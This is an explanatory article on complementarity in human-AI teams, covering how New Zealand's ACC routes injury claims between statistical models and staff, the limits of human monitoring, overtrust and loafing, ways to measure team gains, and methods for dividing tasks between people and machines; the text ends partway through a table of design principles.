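# Complementarity in human-AI teams: dividing work between people and machines, and why overtrust can persist

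## What complementarity, vigilance and overtrust mean

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working toward the same objective. Sometimes both look at the same case, as when a doctor reads a scan with the AI's reading beside it, and sometimes they divide the work, so that a person never sees part of it. Researchers call a team complementary when it gets better results than either the people or the AI would alone. This is the usual reason for having a team, since an organisation could otherwise use only the people or only the AI. A team can be complementary even when its human members are barely attentive, so what the team achieves and how its members behave need separate terms.

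New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public insurer that covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, is a useful example because it has published how its system works. ACC handles about two million claims a year and accepts over 96 per cent of them. In a technical summary, ACC (2018) describes the statistical models that have sorted new claims since September 2018. One model, which ACC built from 12 million past claims, estimates the probability that a claim should be accepted. If the score is high enough, the system accepts the claim immediately. If the score falls just short, a second model estimates the claim's complexity, and the system accepts the claim if it is simple. The rest go to staff, and only staff can decline a claim. Staff also review the whole of any claim with one doubtful diagnosis, such as a form that lists both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning.

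Human-factors researchers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. At ACC, the machine accepts the obvious claims, and staff investigate the rest and make any refusals. Routing is the rule that sends each case to the machine or to a person (many papers use deferral for cases the AI passes on), and the claims left to staff are their retained tasks. ACC's thresholds determine how much work staff retain. According to an internal review of October 2019, attached to ACC's letter *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), the system at first accepted 70 per cent of non-specialist claims. The remainder put the assessment team under considerable pressure, and the automatic decisions were proving accurate, so by early 2019 ACC had lowered the thresholds until the system accepted 90 per cent.

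### A result and an arrangement

"Complementarity" can mean a result or an arrangement, and both meanings appear in the same papers. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a result, in which the team outperforms humans alone and AI alone. The paper later recommends an arrangement, in which each party performs the functions that suit it best. In its example, a bank's AI scores the risk of each loan, while human officers decide the borderline applications and explain the decisions to customers. This arrangement may not produce the result, because the officers might judge borderline loans worse than the model would have.

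Complementarity, when measured, is called complementary team performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020) gives the standard test, which is whether the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI working alone. All three have to be compared on the same cases, or the team may look better only because its cases were easier. The paper's experiments, with more than 1,500 participants, used AI systems chosen to be about as accurate as the people, since that leaves more room for a team to beat both.

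Complementarity potential is the most a team could gain over its better member, and it depends on how much the members' errors overlap. Suppose staff working alone would decide 90 of 100 claims correctly and an AI would decide 85 correctly. If they never err on the same claim, someone who always knew which of them to believe could get all 100 right, ten more than the staff. If the AI also errs on every claim that the staff get wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can beat the staff.

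*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no test of complementarity also ignores the size of the gain and what it costs. A team would pass even if it beat its better member by only one claim in a thousand and cost twice as much.

ACC clearly divides work between staff and AI, but it is harder to say whether the team does better than either would alone. According to its review, ACC now approves 65 per cent of claims within an hour of submission, against less than 20 per cent before, and wrong acceptances are rare. Neither figure compares the team with staff working alone. It is also unclear what "the AI alone" would mean, since the system has no power to refuse anyone.

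### Why watching a machine is poor work for a person

ACC does have staff monitor the models at one point in the process. Every week they check about 650 claims that the models have marked as acceptable. After 37,000 checks, they had found seven claims that ACC should have declined, which is roughly one in 5,300, or one every eight weeks for the whole team. But staff may have missed others. If they were approving claims without checking them carefully, they would find fewer errors and the models would look more accurate. ACC could test for this by adding a claim it knows to be bad to the weekly sample, which is known as a seeded error.

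*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic case against giving people this kind of job. It starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

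Monitoring fails first because, as Bainbridge writes, citing studies by Mackworth from 1950, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

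The plant installed the computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear on what grounds the operator can overrule them. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Taking over is also difficult, because manual skills fade without use and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture.

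This argument draws on other people's studies, and the half-hour figure may not apply to work like ACC's. Someone there who opens a new file every few minutes has more to hold their attention than an operator watching a steady dial. The point about long good service probably does apply, since it depends on the machine's record and not on what the screen shows. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports similar findings from recent work on incentives by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI errors become rarer. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written thirty years after Bainbridge, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

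If people make poor monitors, designers have reason to look for a better role for them. One old answer is the "Fitts list", which assigns people and machines the tasks each does best. This is very nearly complementarity as an arrangement, but Bainbridge already thought it insufficient because it leaves out how the person and the computer fit together and how to keep up the person's skills and motivation. Bainbridge turned instead to computers that support a human decision-maker, for instance by giving advice, catching slips or taking over some work when the load is heavy. Healthcare staff made a similar distinction in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*. They worried about AI that creates "vigilance dependencies", such as having to cross-check every area that a system highlights on a chest X-ray. They preferred to use AI as an additional check on the clinician's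 own review.

### Attention is one question and results another

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean roughly what Mackworth studied, the ability to keep attending to a source of rare signals. In a newer usage, it is closer to an attitude. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a spectrum from opposition (extreme distrust of an algorithm) to loafing (extreme complacency or bias in its favour), with "algorithmic vigilance" as the ideal midpoint. They regard both extremes as harmful to the team, but expect curbing aversion to matter more in the longer term than curbing excessive enthusiasm.

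A person can be vigilant in one sense but not the other. ACC also uses AI on its long-term claims. According to Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use*, the system flags cases for further review and recommends next steps, while staff make the final decisions on entitlements and exits. An employee who studied each of these files with complete concentration but rejected every recommendation out of dislike for the software would be vigilant in Mackworth's sense, yet would sit at the opposition end of Zerilli and colleagues' spectrum. A colleague with a sensible view of the software may be too tired by four o'clock to keep paying attention. When work is divided between people and machines, vigilance requires both sustained, critical attention to what the machine does and readiness to overrule it.

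Vigilance concerns how a person pays attention, while complementarity concerns who does what and with what result, so neither guarantees the other. Bainbridge mentions a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it. The operators were vigilant enough to check the computer, but they still made the decisions themselves, so the checking only added to their workload.

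A field experiment with recruiters shows how a team can fail on both counts, though people disagree about what went wrong. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, and tests it on 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. On that account, the recruiters with the better AI paid less attention. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own, and that the recruiters' interventions lowered this to 74 per cent. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. On both readings, the team was not complementary. They differ over whether the recruiters paid too little attention or intervened too much, and the number of interventions cannot settle this, because a person can overrule a machine carelessly.

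| | Vigilant | Not vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| **Complementary** | Clinicians with training in questioning the AI's output, using a system that supplies evidence for it, outperform both clinicians alone and the AI alone (Gonzalez and colleagues) | An insurer's AI accepts simple claims almost without error. Staff wave through the sample they should be checking, but decide the difficult claims better than the AI could (invented case) |
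| **Not complementary** | Operators make every decision themselves and check the computer as well, and the system does worse than without the computer (Ephrath's study, in Bainbridge) | Recruiters with a good AI pay less attention, and the team does worse than the AI alone (the reading in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) |

The invented insurer is an awkward case because its results are good even though staff skip checks. The AI seldom errs on simple claims, so those checks would have caught almost nothing. Skipping them becomes a problem if the AI gets worse. ACC's consultants advised rebuilding the models if wrong acceptances passed 30 in every 20,000 claims checked, and the highest count by late 2019 was five. This threshold is sensible, but it raises Bainbridge's question about the broken alarm again. Here the alarm is the people doing the checks, and it only works if they notice bad claims.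 If they stopped reading the claims, the count would stay at zero while the models deteriorated.

### Overtrust, complacency and loafing

When attention does slip, three different things may be going on, and the literature often runs them together.

Overtrust is a belief, or at least an attitude, that places more trust in a machine than its reliability in the situation justifies. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites a definition by Wagner and colleagues in which a person underestimates how likely the machine is to fail, how serious a failure would be, or both. ACC's review shows where staff could easily make the first mistake. In most of the wrong acceptances that staff found, the accident on the form could not plausibly have caused the injury, and the models had no mechanism for spotting this. An employee who assumed that they did would be overtrusting them, even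 if the employee worked hard.

Automation complacency is the behaviour of checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working well. Aroyo and colleagues similarly describe complacency as a lack of vigilance over how a system functions. They see overtrust as more active, since the person credits the system with more capability than it has. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds three elements common to most definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance fails as a result. The third element is debatable because it implies that someone who skims the weekly sample in a month when no bad claims come up has not been complacent.

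The first element matters more for teams that divide their work, because somebody who is not monitoring the machine cannot be complacent in this sense. An ACC assessor who handles only the claims that the system refers has no automatic decisions to check, so this arrangement seems to remove complacency for that person. The assessor may still overtrust the system, by assuming that it has already screened a referred claim for something it does not check and reading the file less carefully as a result.

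The assessor may also put in less effort. Social loafing means working less hard on a task as part of a team than on the same task alone. It can affect a person's own share of the work even when the machine's share is faultless, and even when the person knows exactly how reliable the machine is.

"Loafing" also has a second meaning. Zerilli and colleagues use it for extreme complacency toward the algorithm. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use "algorithmic loafing" for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. Evidence of this second kind of loafing comes from tasks where the AI has already offered an answer, so it does not directly show how hard people work on the cases the AI leaves to them.

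## Measuring whether a person and an AI do better together

To apply the test for complementary team performance, researchers usually express the results of the person, the AI and the team as losses, numbers that rise as decisions get worse. For insurance claims the loss could be the share of wrong decisions, and for house valuations it could be the average distance from the actual price. If H is the person's average loss, A the AI's and T the team's, the team passes when

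T < min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of the two individual losses, so a team that only equals its better member fails.

Many studies use an easier comparison and test only whether people do better with the AI than without it. A team can pass that test and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with results from Cabrera and colleagues, who ran the same experiment on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. At classifying pictures of birds, the team did better than either alone: people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

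Vaccaro and colleagues accept the easier comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. ACC is in roughly that position, since only its staff can decline a claim, so it could reasonably ask whether the system helps them. But that comparison would not show whether the staff improve on the system's own judgement.

### A thousand claims

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, 700 routine and 300 difficult. Its AI decides 95 per cent of the routine claims correctly but only 60 per cent of the difficult ones. An experienced assessor decides 85 per cent of each kind correctly. The insurer could use either one for all the claims, or give the routine claims to the AI and the difficult ones to the assessor.

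| | Routine claims right (of 700) | Difficult claims right (of 300) | Total right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 | 180 | 845 | 0.155 |
| Person alone | 595 | 255 | 850 | 0.150 |
| Divided team | 665 (AI) | 255 (person) | 920 | 0.080 |

The divided team gets 70 more claims right than the assessor, who beats the AI by only five. On a sample of this size, chance could easily move either individual total by about ten claims, so the insurer can't conclude from that lead of five that the assessor is better than the AI. The team's lead of 70 is well beyond what chance would explain.

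The two totals also don't show whether dividing the claims would help. An AI that got 84.5 per cent of both kinds right would have the same total, but giving it the routine claims would make the results slightly worse. The division helps here because the assessor and the AI are each clearly better at one kind of claim, and because someone can tell the two kinds apart before anybody decides them. The gain also depends on the assessor working as carefully on the 300 difficult claims as on the full 1,000, since any drop in effort lowers the total of 920.

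Once the insurer has divided the work, its ordinary records could mislead a manager into thinking that the assessor is less accurate than the AI. They show the AI getting 95 per cent of its claims right and the assessor 85 per cent, but the assessor has the harder claims, and the AI would get only 60 per cent of those right. To recover the totals of 845 and 850, the insurer would have to have both of them decide the same sample of easier and harder claims. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that this takes more record-keeping than measuring an AI's accuracy. It recommends recording, for each case, the person's answer, the AI's answer, the team's answer and the procedure that led to the team's answer.

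### How much a team could gain

The insurer knows that the team passed the test, but not whether 920 is a good score for this team. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to work this out. It defines complementarity potential as the better member's entire loss, min(H, A), because a perfect team would remove all of it, and then divides this potential into two parts.

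The inherent part consists of errors that the team could avoid by using its weaker member's answer in cases where only that member is right. It shrinks as the members' errors overlap more. The collaborative part covers cases where both are wrong alone, so the team must work out an answer that neither started with. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, a radiologist suspects cancer and an AI finds none. After the radiologist sees which regions of the scan led to the AI's answer, they might together reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

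Hemmer and colleagues give a numerical example with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The AI is the better member, so the potential is 13 cases, of which eight are inherent (only the person is right) and five are collaborative (both are wrong). If the team gets nine wrong, it has removed four of the AI's 13 errors, which they call the complementarity effect, and has realised 31 per cent of the potential. The team reaches this net gain of four by getting right three of the eight inherent cases and three of the five collaborative ones, but getting wrong two that the AI had right.

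We can apply the same accounting to the 1,000 claims by assuming that the assessor and the AI err independently within each kind of claim. The assessor makes 150 errors, so the potential is 150. The AI would be right on about 127 of those claims, and both would be wrong on the other 23. The divided team realises 70 of the potential 150, or 47 per cent. It gets right about 100 routine claims that the assessor would have got wrong, and gets wrong about 30 that the assessor would have got right. It also forgoes about 27 difficult claims that the AI would have got right and the assessor gets wrong, because the assessor handles those alone. An insurer could therefore do better than 920, but only by finding out which of the two to believe on individual claims, which takes time.

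### Two sources of gain, and an experiment on each

Members of a team make different errors for two reasons, according to Hemmer and colleagues. They may have different information, as when a doctor has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the scan. Or they may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. The researchers tested each reason in a separate online experiment. In both experiments, participants answered every question alone, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer, which counted as the team's.

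The experiment on information used house prices. The AI, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), estimated prices from the street, city, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and floor area. Its average error on the 15 houses in the test was $163,080. All 101 participants saw the same data as the AI, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

| Average error | Without photograph (53 people) | With photograph (48 people) |
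|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |

The team was clearly better than the AI when people had the photograph, but its small lead without the photograph could have been chance. People with the photograph also used a larger share of the available gain, although Hemmer and colleagues had thought that people who knew something the AI did not might dismiss its estimates. The photograph improved people's own estimates by about $51,000 but the team's by only $12,000. The team with the photograph realised only about 9 per cent of its total potential of $163,080.

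In the experiment on capability, 144 people sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories such as dog, car and airplane. One group of 76 worked with an ordinary image classifier. The other 68 worked with a complementary classifier, which the researchers had trained on people's answers as well as the correct ones so that it would handle the images people find hard. Both classifiers got 26.7 per cent of the images wrong, and people alone got about 30 per cent wrong. Teams with the ordinary classifier had an error rate of 24.7 per cent, slightly but significantly better than the classifier alone. Teams with the complementary classifier had an error rate of 14.6 per cent. The complementary classifier raised the inherent potential from 6.4 to 24.8 percentage points, and people realised 89 per cent of it, compared with 58 per cent with the ordinary classifier.

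The two classifiers were equally accurate on the 15 images in the experiment but affected team performance very differently. Hemmer and colleagues chose those images so that the classifiers would score equally and err on different ones. Across the whole set of test images, the complementary classifier had a higher error rate, at 33.8 per cent against 26.7 per cent. An organisation that adopted such a system would give up some accuracy for a better fit with its staff, and the experiment does not establish whether the team would do better on ordinary images. Participants also rejected the complementary classifier's help on some images where it was right, which lowered the team's accuracy by roughly ten percentage points.

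The two experiments provide little evidence about effort, because participants had to commit to their own answer on every case and so could not leave the work to the AI. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may have changed how people behaved, and that people who see the AI's answer first may think less about the case. They list motivation and engagement among the factors their experiments leave out.

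### Why a better AI can leave less room for a team

The house-price experiment suggests that a team gains when its members know different things. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the person sees the AI's recommendation on every case and makes the final decision. The evidence about a case consists of many small cues. The person has some and the AI has some, and whoever has more makes a more precise estimate. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It is close to 1 if the AI mostly re-reads the X-ray the radiologist has just read, and close to 0 if it relies on patient records the radiologist has not seen.

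Amin and colleagues show that overlap should stay about the same as an AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of evidence, because it picks up new and familiar cues in constant proportion. The overlap may change if the AI gets a new kind of sensor or if people start looking at different things.

A perfectly rational person would account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and give weight to the AI's advice only for the information it adds. They could never do worse with the AI than without it, and there would be no reason to let the AI decide alone. Real people often treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect.

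An example from the paper shows how much it can matter whether a doctor and an AI use independent evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, it is about 83 per cent. But if the AI has only reprocessed the doctor's evidence and must agree with the doctor, the second flag adds nothing. The chance is still about 6.5 per cent, although a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is about 83 per cent.

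To see what this does to complementarity, let b, h and a be the precision of general background knowledge, of the person's information and of the AI's information. Let r be the overlap, and let S be b + h + a. The average squared error of a person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap is

1/S + 2ra/S²

The first term is the error the person would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when r is zero. The person alone has an error of 1/(b + h) and the AI alone has an error of 1/(b + a). Comparing the three gives the range of AI precision in which the team beats both members. If b and h are both 1, so that an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person, the formulas give these ranges:

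| Overlap | The team beats both members when the AI's precision is |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | between 0 and 2.56 |
| 0.50 | between 0 and 1.41 |
| 0.60 | between 0.40 and 1.21 |
| 0.70 | between 0.80 and 1.06 |
| 0.75 or more | never |

More overlap narrows the range from both ends. At the lower end, a weak AI with high overlap adds little new evidence, and counting the old evidence twice does more harm than the new evidence does good, so the person does better alone. This happens only when the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. At the upper end, a strong AI already has most of the useful evidence. The person can still add some, but double-counting does more harm than their contribution does good, so the AI does better alone. When the overlap is high enough, the two limits meet, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes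 more precise than the person.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, automation will eventually outperform human-AI teams unless people get better at using AI. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, much as Hemmer and colleagues did with their complementary classifier. They also recommend designing interfaces that separate what is new in a recommendation from what the person already knows.

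These conclusions come from a model, so the table is not a forecast for a particular workplace. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. The model also assumes that the person has an accurate idea of how reliable the AI is, which excludes overtrust, and that the person never learns from experience. It applies less directly when people and machines divide the work. In the 1,000-claim example, the assessor never sees an AI recommendation on a difficult claim, and so cannot count the same information twice. However, the assessor also goes uncorrected on the 27 difficult claims where the AI could have helped.

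### What teams achieve on average

The best-known attempt to combine the evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64. The stricter test of complementarity compares the team with whichever of the person and the AI was better alone, and there teams did worse by 0.23.

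Results depended heavily on the type of task and on whether the person or the AI was better at it. Teams fell short of their better member by 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, but beat their better member by 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Teams also beat their better member by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer, which would explain the contrast between the birds and the hotel reviews.

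In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person received input from the AI and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but it came from only four comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about dividing work, though it provides a lot about people who take advice from an AI.

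*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers, so the averages may not hold for current systems. To address this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use AI agents to find papers on generative AI, extract the results and update the averages as new studies appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

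This time the researchers found that teams in which people and the AI had some division of labour, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, did better on both comparisons. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The researchers call for controlled experiments on the question.

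Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone, so about seven in eight could not have shown complementarity. The averages also depend on agents reading papers correctly. The researchers checked by hand only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. Most disagreements arose because the second model could not access the full text.

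Poor results may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the studies told participants in any condition what the right answers were. Without that information, people can hardly learn when the AI is reliable. When participants saw explanations of the AI's answers but not the outcomes, teams fell short of their better member by 0.31. When they saw both, teams beat their better member by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. No study varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so Berger and colleagues treat its benefit as a possibility that needs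 testing. If feedback does help, the person who never learns in Amin and colleagues' model is too pessimistic a picture of an assessor who finds out every month which decisions were wrong.

Health care shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams did better than either member alone less often than expected. In a randomised study by Guido and colleagues, described in the same article, staff who used an AI to screen cancer patients for clinical trials matched the accuracy of manual chart review in much less time. A hospital would probably value the time saved, but a test based on accuracy alone doesn't measure it.

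### What a gain in accuracy leaves out

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* makes time and cost part of a broader objection. It argues that a team's gain over its better member does not settle whether a patient, a manager or a regulator has good reason to accept the team's decisions. The test is relative, so two poor decision-makers can pass it by doing slightly better together. It also averages over cases. In the 1,000-claim example, the insurer could reach 920 while deciding one group of customers' claims worse than before. And because the test needs the correct answers, it can only describe past cases. It cannot show whether an assessor should trust the AI on the current claim, or whether last year's gain survived the latest software update.

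Conversely, a good team may fail the test. If an AI made no errors, no team could beat it, but a person who always followed it would still make reliable decisions.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* proposes treating past complementarity as one of several indications that a team is reliable. This draws on computational reliabilism, a theory that people may accept a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. The evidence for reliability is of three kinds. The first is performance, including complementarity, its stability over time and error rates for different groups of people. The second is whether the procedure suits the task, for example whether the AI predicts the right thing and whether anyone has tested it under the conditions of use. The third is how the organisation trains staff, monitors the system, assigns responsibility for errors and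 handles updates. The paper turns these into a checklist for designers to complete before deployment. It advises regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then aim only to meet that requirement and neglect the other evidence.

The checklist would catch problems that a single score misses. It is less helpful when the indicators conflict, because the paper leaves each field to decide how to weight them. A team with a large past gain but poor monitoring might count as reliable in one hospital and unreliable in another.

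For cost, the paper offers a formula:

net gain = (min(H, A) − T) − k × c

Here c is the time or money needed to run the team, and k is the smallest improvement the organisation will accept per unit of c. For example, k might be high for a hospital with few specialists and low for a training course. An organisation may already have set k implicitly, for instance through a rule that a case gets an extra minute of expert review only if this reduces errors by a stated amount.

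How much the divided team gains depends on what the insurer would otherwise do. Suppose a difficult claim takes the assessor 20 minutes. Compared with using the AI for everything, the divided team gets 75 more claims right and takes 100 hours of the assessor's time, or 80 minutes for each additional correct decision. Compared with using the assessor for everything, it gets 70 more right and saves the time the assessor would have spent on 700 routine claims. The formula uses only the second comparison, because the assessor alone gets five more claims right than the AI alone. But the AI is almost as accurate and takes none of the assessor's time, so an insurer should make both comparisons.

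In the paper's example of a gain too small to justify the extra work, a forensic laboratory compares voices on robbery calls with recordings of suspects. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. But each additional round of comparison takes up the examiner's time and must be documented well enough to withstand cross-examination, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory accepts the small gain where it takes little extra work, and otherwise relies on peer review, proficiency tests and strict limits on which recordings the software may be used on.

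## Dividing a task into parts for people and machines

In the 1,000-claim example, each claim went to either the AI or the assessor. An organisation can also split a single claim between a person and a machine. Processing a claim involves checking that the form is complete, working out what kind of accident it describes and deciding whether the insurance covers the injury, and a machine could do any of these. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, someone has to divide the work.

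### Lists of strengths, and Jordan's reply

The best-known way to divide work comes from a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The list has 11 statements about what people or machines do better. People are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule. Machines react faster, do repetitive work more reliably and are better at deduction. A designer who applied the list literally would automate everything machines do better and leave the rest to people. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

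Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than many of their followers. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and keeping up skills might matter too. But a 1997 review by Older and colleagues found that practitioners still used such lists more than any other technique.

In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in these lists but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe human work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed and accuracy. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can usually build a machine that scores better, so the method tends to leave no people in the system. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary. Because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, he thought a designer should use each to make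 up for the other. Fitts had noticed the same difficulty by 1962, when he wrote that if we understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a device to do it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that comparing people with machines also affected the people who kept their jobs. Human engineering used training, design and automation to make them perform as reliably as the machines.

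Jordan's reply is a principle, and a designer would still need a way to decide which parts of a claim to automate.

### A part that nobody has to watch

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan proposed one in 2019, under the name "dynamic/complementary allocation of function". They start from the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Experts do this as much as novices, and training does little to prevent it, so they look for ways around the problem. They find three:

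- (a) use a machine that is plainly unreliable, because people stay alert to its mistakes
- (b) automate only some parts of the task
- (c) wait until the machine is nearly perfect.

Their preferred arrangement combines (b) and (c). Suppose a decision consists of four smaller ones, d0, d1, d2 and d3. The person makes the first three, the machine makes d3, and the person ignores d3. This only works if the machine is so reliable at d3 that nobody needs to watch it. Otherwise the person has three decisions to make and a machine to supervise as well, and people supervise less carefully when they have other work to do. Automating only a small part of a task therefore doesn't protect against complacency, but it is easier to find a machine good enough to do a small part. At many airports, for example, a machine checks passports, while customs officers and sniffer dogs handle the parts that nobody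 has managed to automate.

Under option (a), the person cannot ignore d3. A judge who receives a program's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend still has to consider that question, so both are working on the same part. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues call this arrangement supplementary rather than complementary. It can be useful when the program has information that the judge lacks. But if the program improves, the judge may gradually start deferring to it without anyone having decided that it is good enough to defer to.

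Zerilli, Knott and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard for whether a system is reliable enough, but a system can be better than people and still be far from perfect. One of their own examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a group of legal experts.

In the 1,000-claim example, the AI got 35 of the 700 routine claims wrong. An assessor who redid all 700 and always overruled the AI when they disagreed would correct about 30 of those errors but introduce about 100 new ones, so the insurer is better off leaving the AI's decisions alone. Whether 35 errors are acceptable depends on what happens to the affected claimants.

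### The New Zealand case

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues applied their approach to a system ACC was about to launch for new claims. In their account, each claim goes through three checkpoints, and staff take over any claim that fails one. The first checks that the form is complete and the claimant is eligible. The second searches the description of the accident for words that identify its type, such as "fall" or "rugby accident". The third uses the two statistical models to decide on cover.

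ACC's technical summary describes the second step differently. The software classifies the accident only for purposes such as statistics and injury prevention. If the classification fails, a staff member fills in the missing field and the cover decision goes ahead regardless. The cover model separately searches the same text for words that have often led to refusals.

That model adds up points for each feature of a claim. The diagnosis counts for more than everything else combined, and the claimant's age counts least. The delay in lodging the claim, where the accident happened, any recent refusals and the record of the doctor or clinic that lodged it fall in between. Some of the 80,000 possible diagnoses are too rare for a reliable estimate. If ACC had seen a diagnosis fewer than 30 times, or accepted it fewer than 20 times, the developers gave it a score of −1,234.5, low enough to send the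 claim to staff whatever else was on the form.

The complexity model uses features associated with cost, such as time off work and past payments. ACC is less sure of simple claims that narrowly miss the threshold, but it accepts them because they cost too little to be worth investigating further.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues particularly admire the rule that the system can accept claims but not decline them. This rule makes a high-stakes decision low-stakes, because any mistake the system makes favours the claimant. ACC meets their strict condition partly through accuracy and partly by automating a part of the task where errors do little harm. Errors can still do some harm, because ACC can revisit cover later, when the claimant may already have begun treatment and expect ACC to pay.

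They judged the system against six principles and thought it did well on at least three. They did not rate it on co-evolution or pragmatism, so the entries for those two are based on ACC's documents.

| Principle | What it asks for | ACC's claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Clear responsibility for each part | Yes: the machine accepts obvious claims and staff decide the rest |
| Complementarity | Each part goes to whoever does it better, and people do not interfere with the machine's part | Yes, according to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues |
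| Dynamism | Work can pass back and forth where both are competent | No, but they think it would add little here |
| Co-evolution | Users can adapt the tool as their needs change | Partly: ACC can move the thresholds and add key terms |
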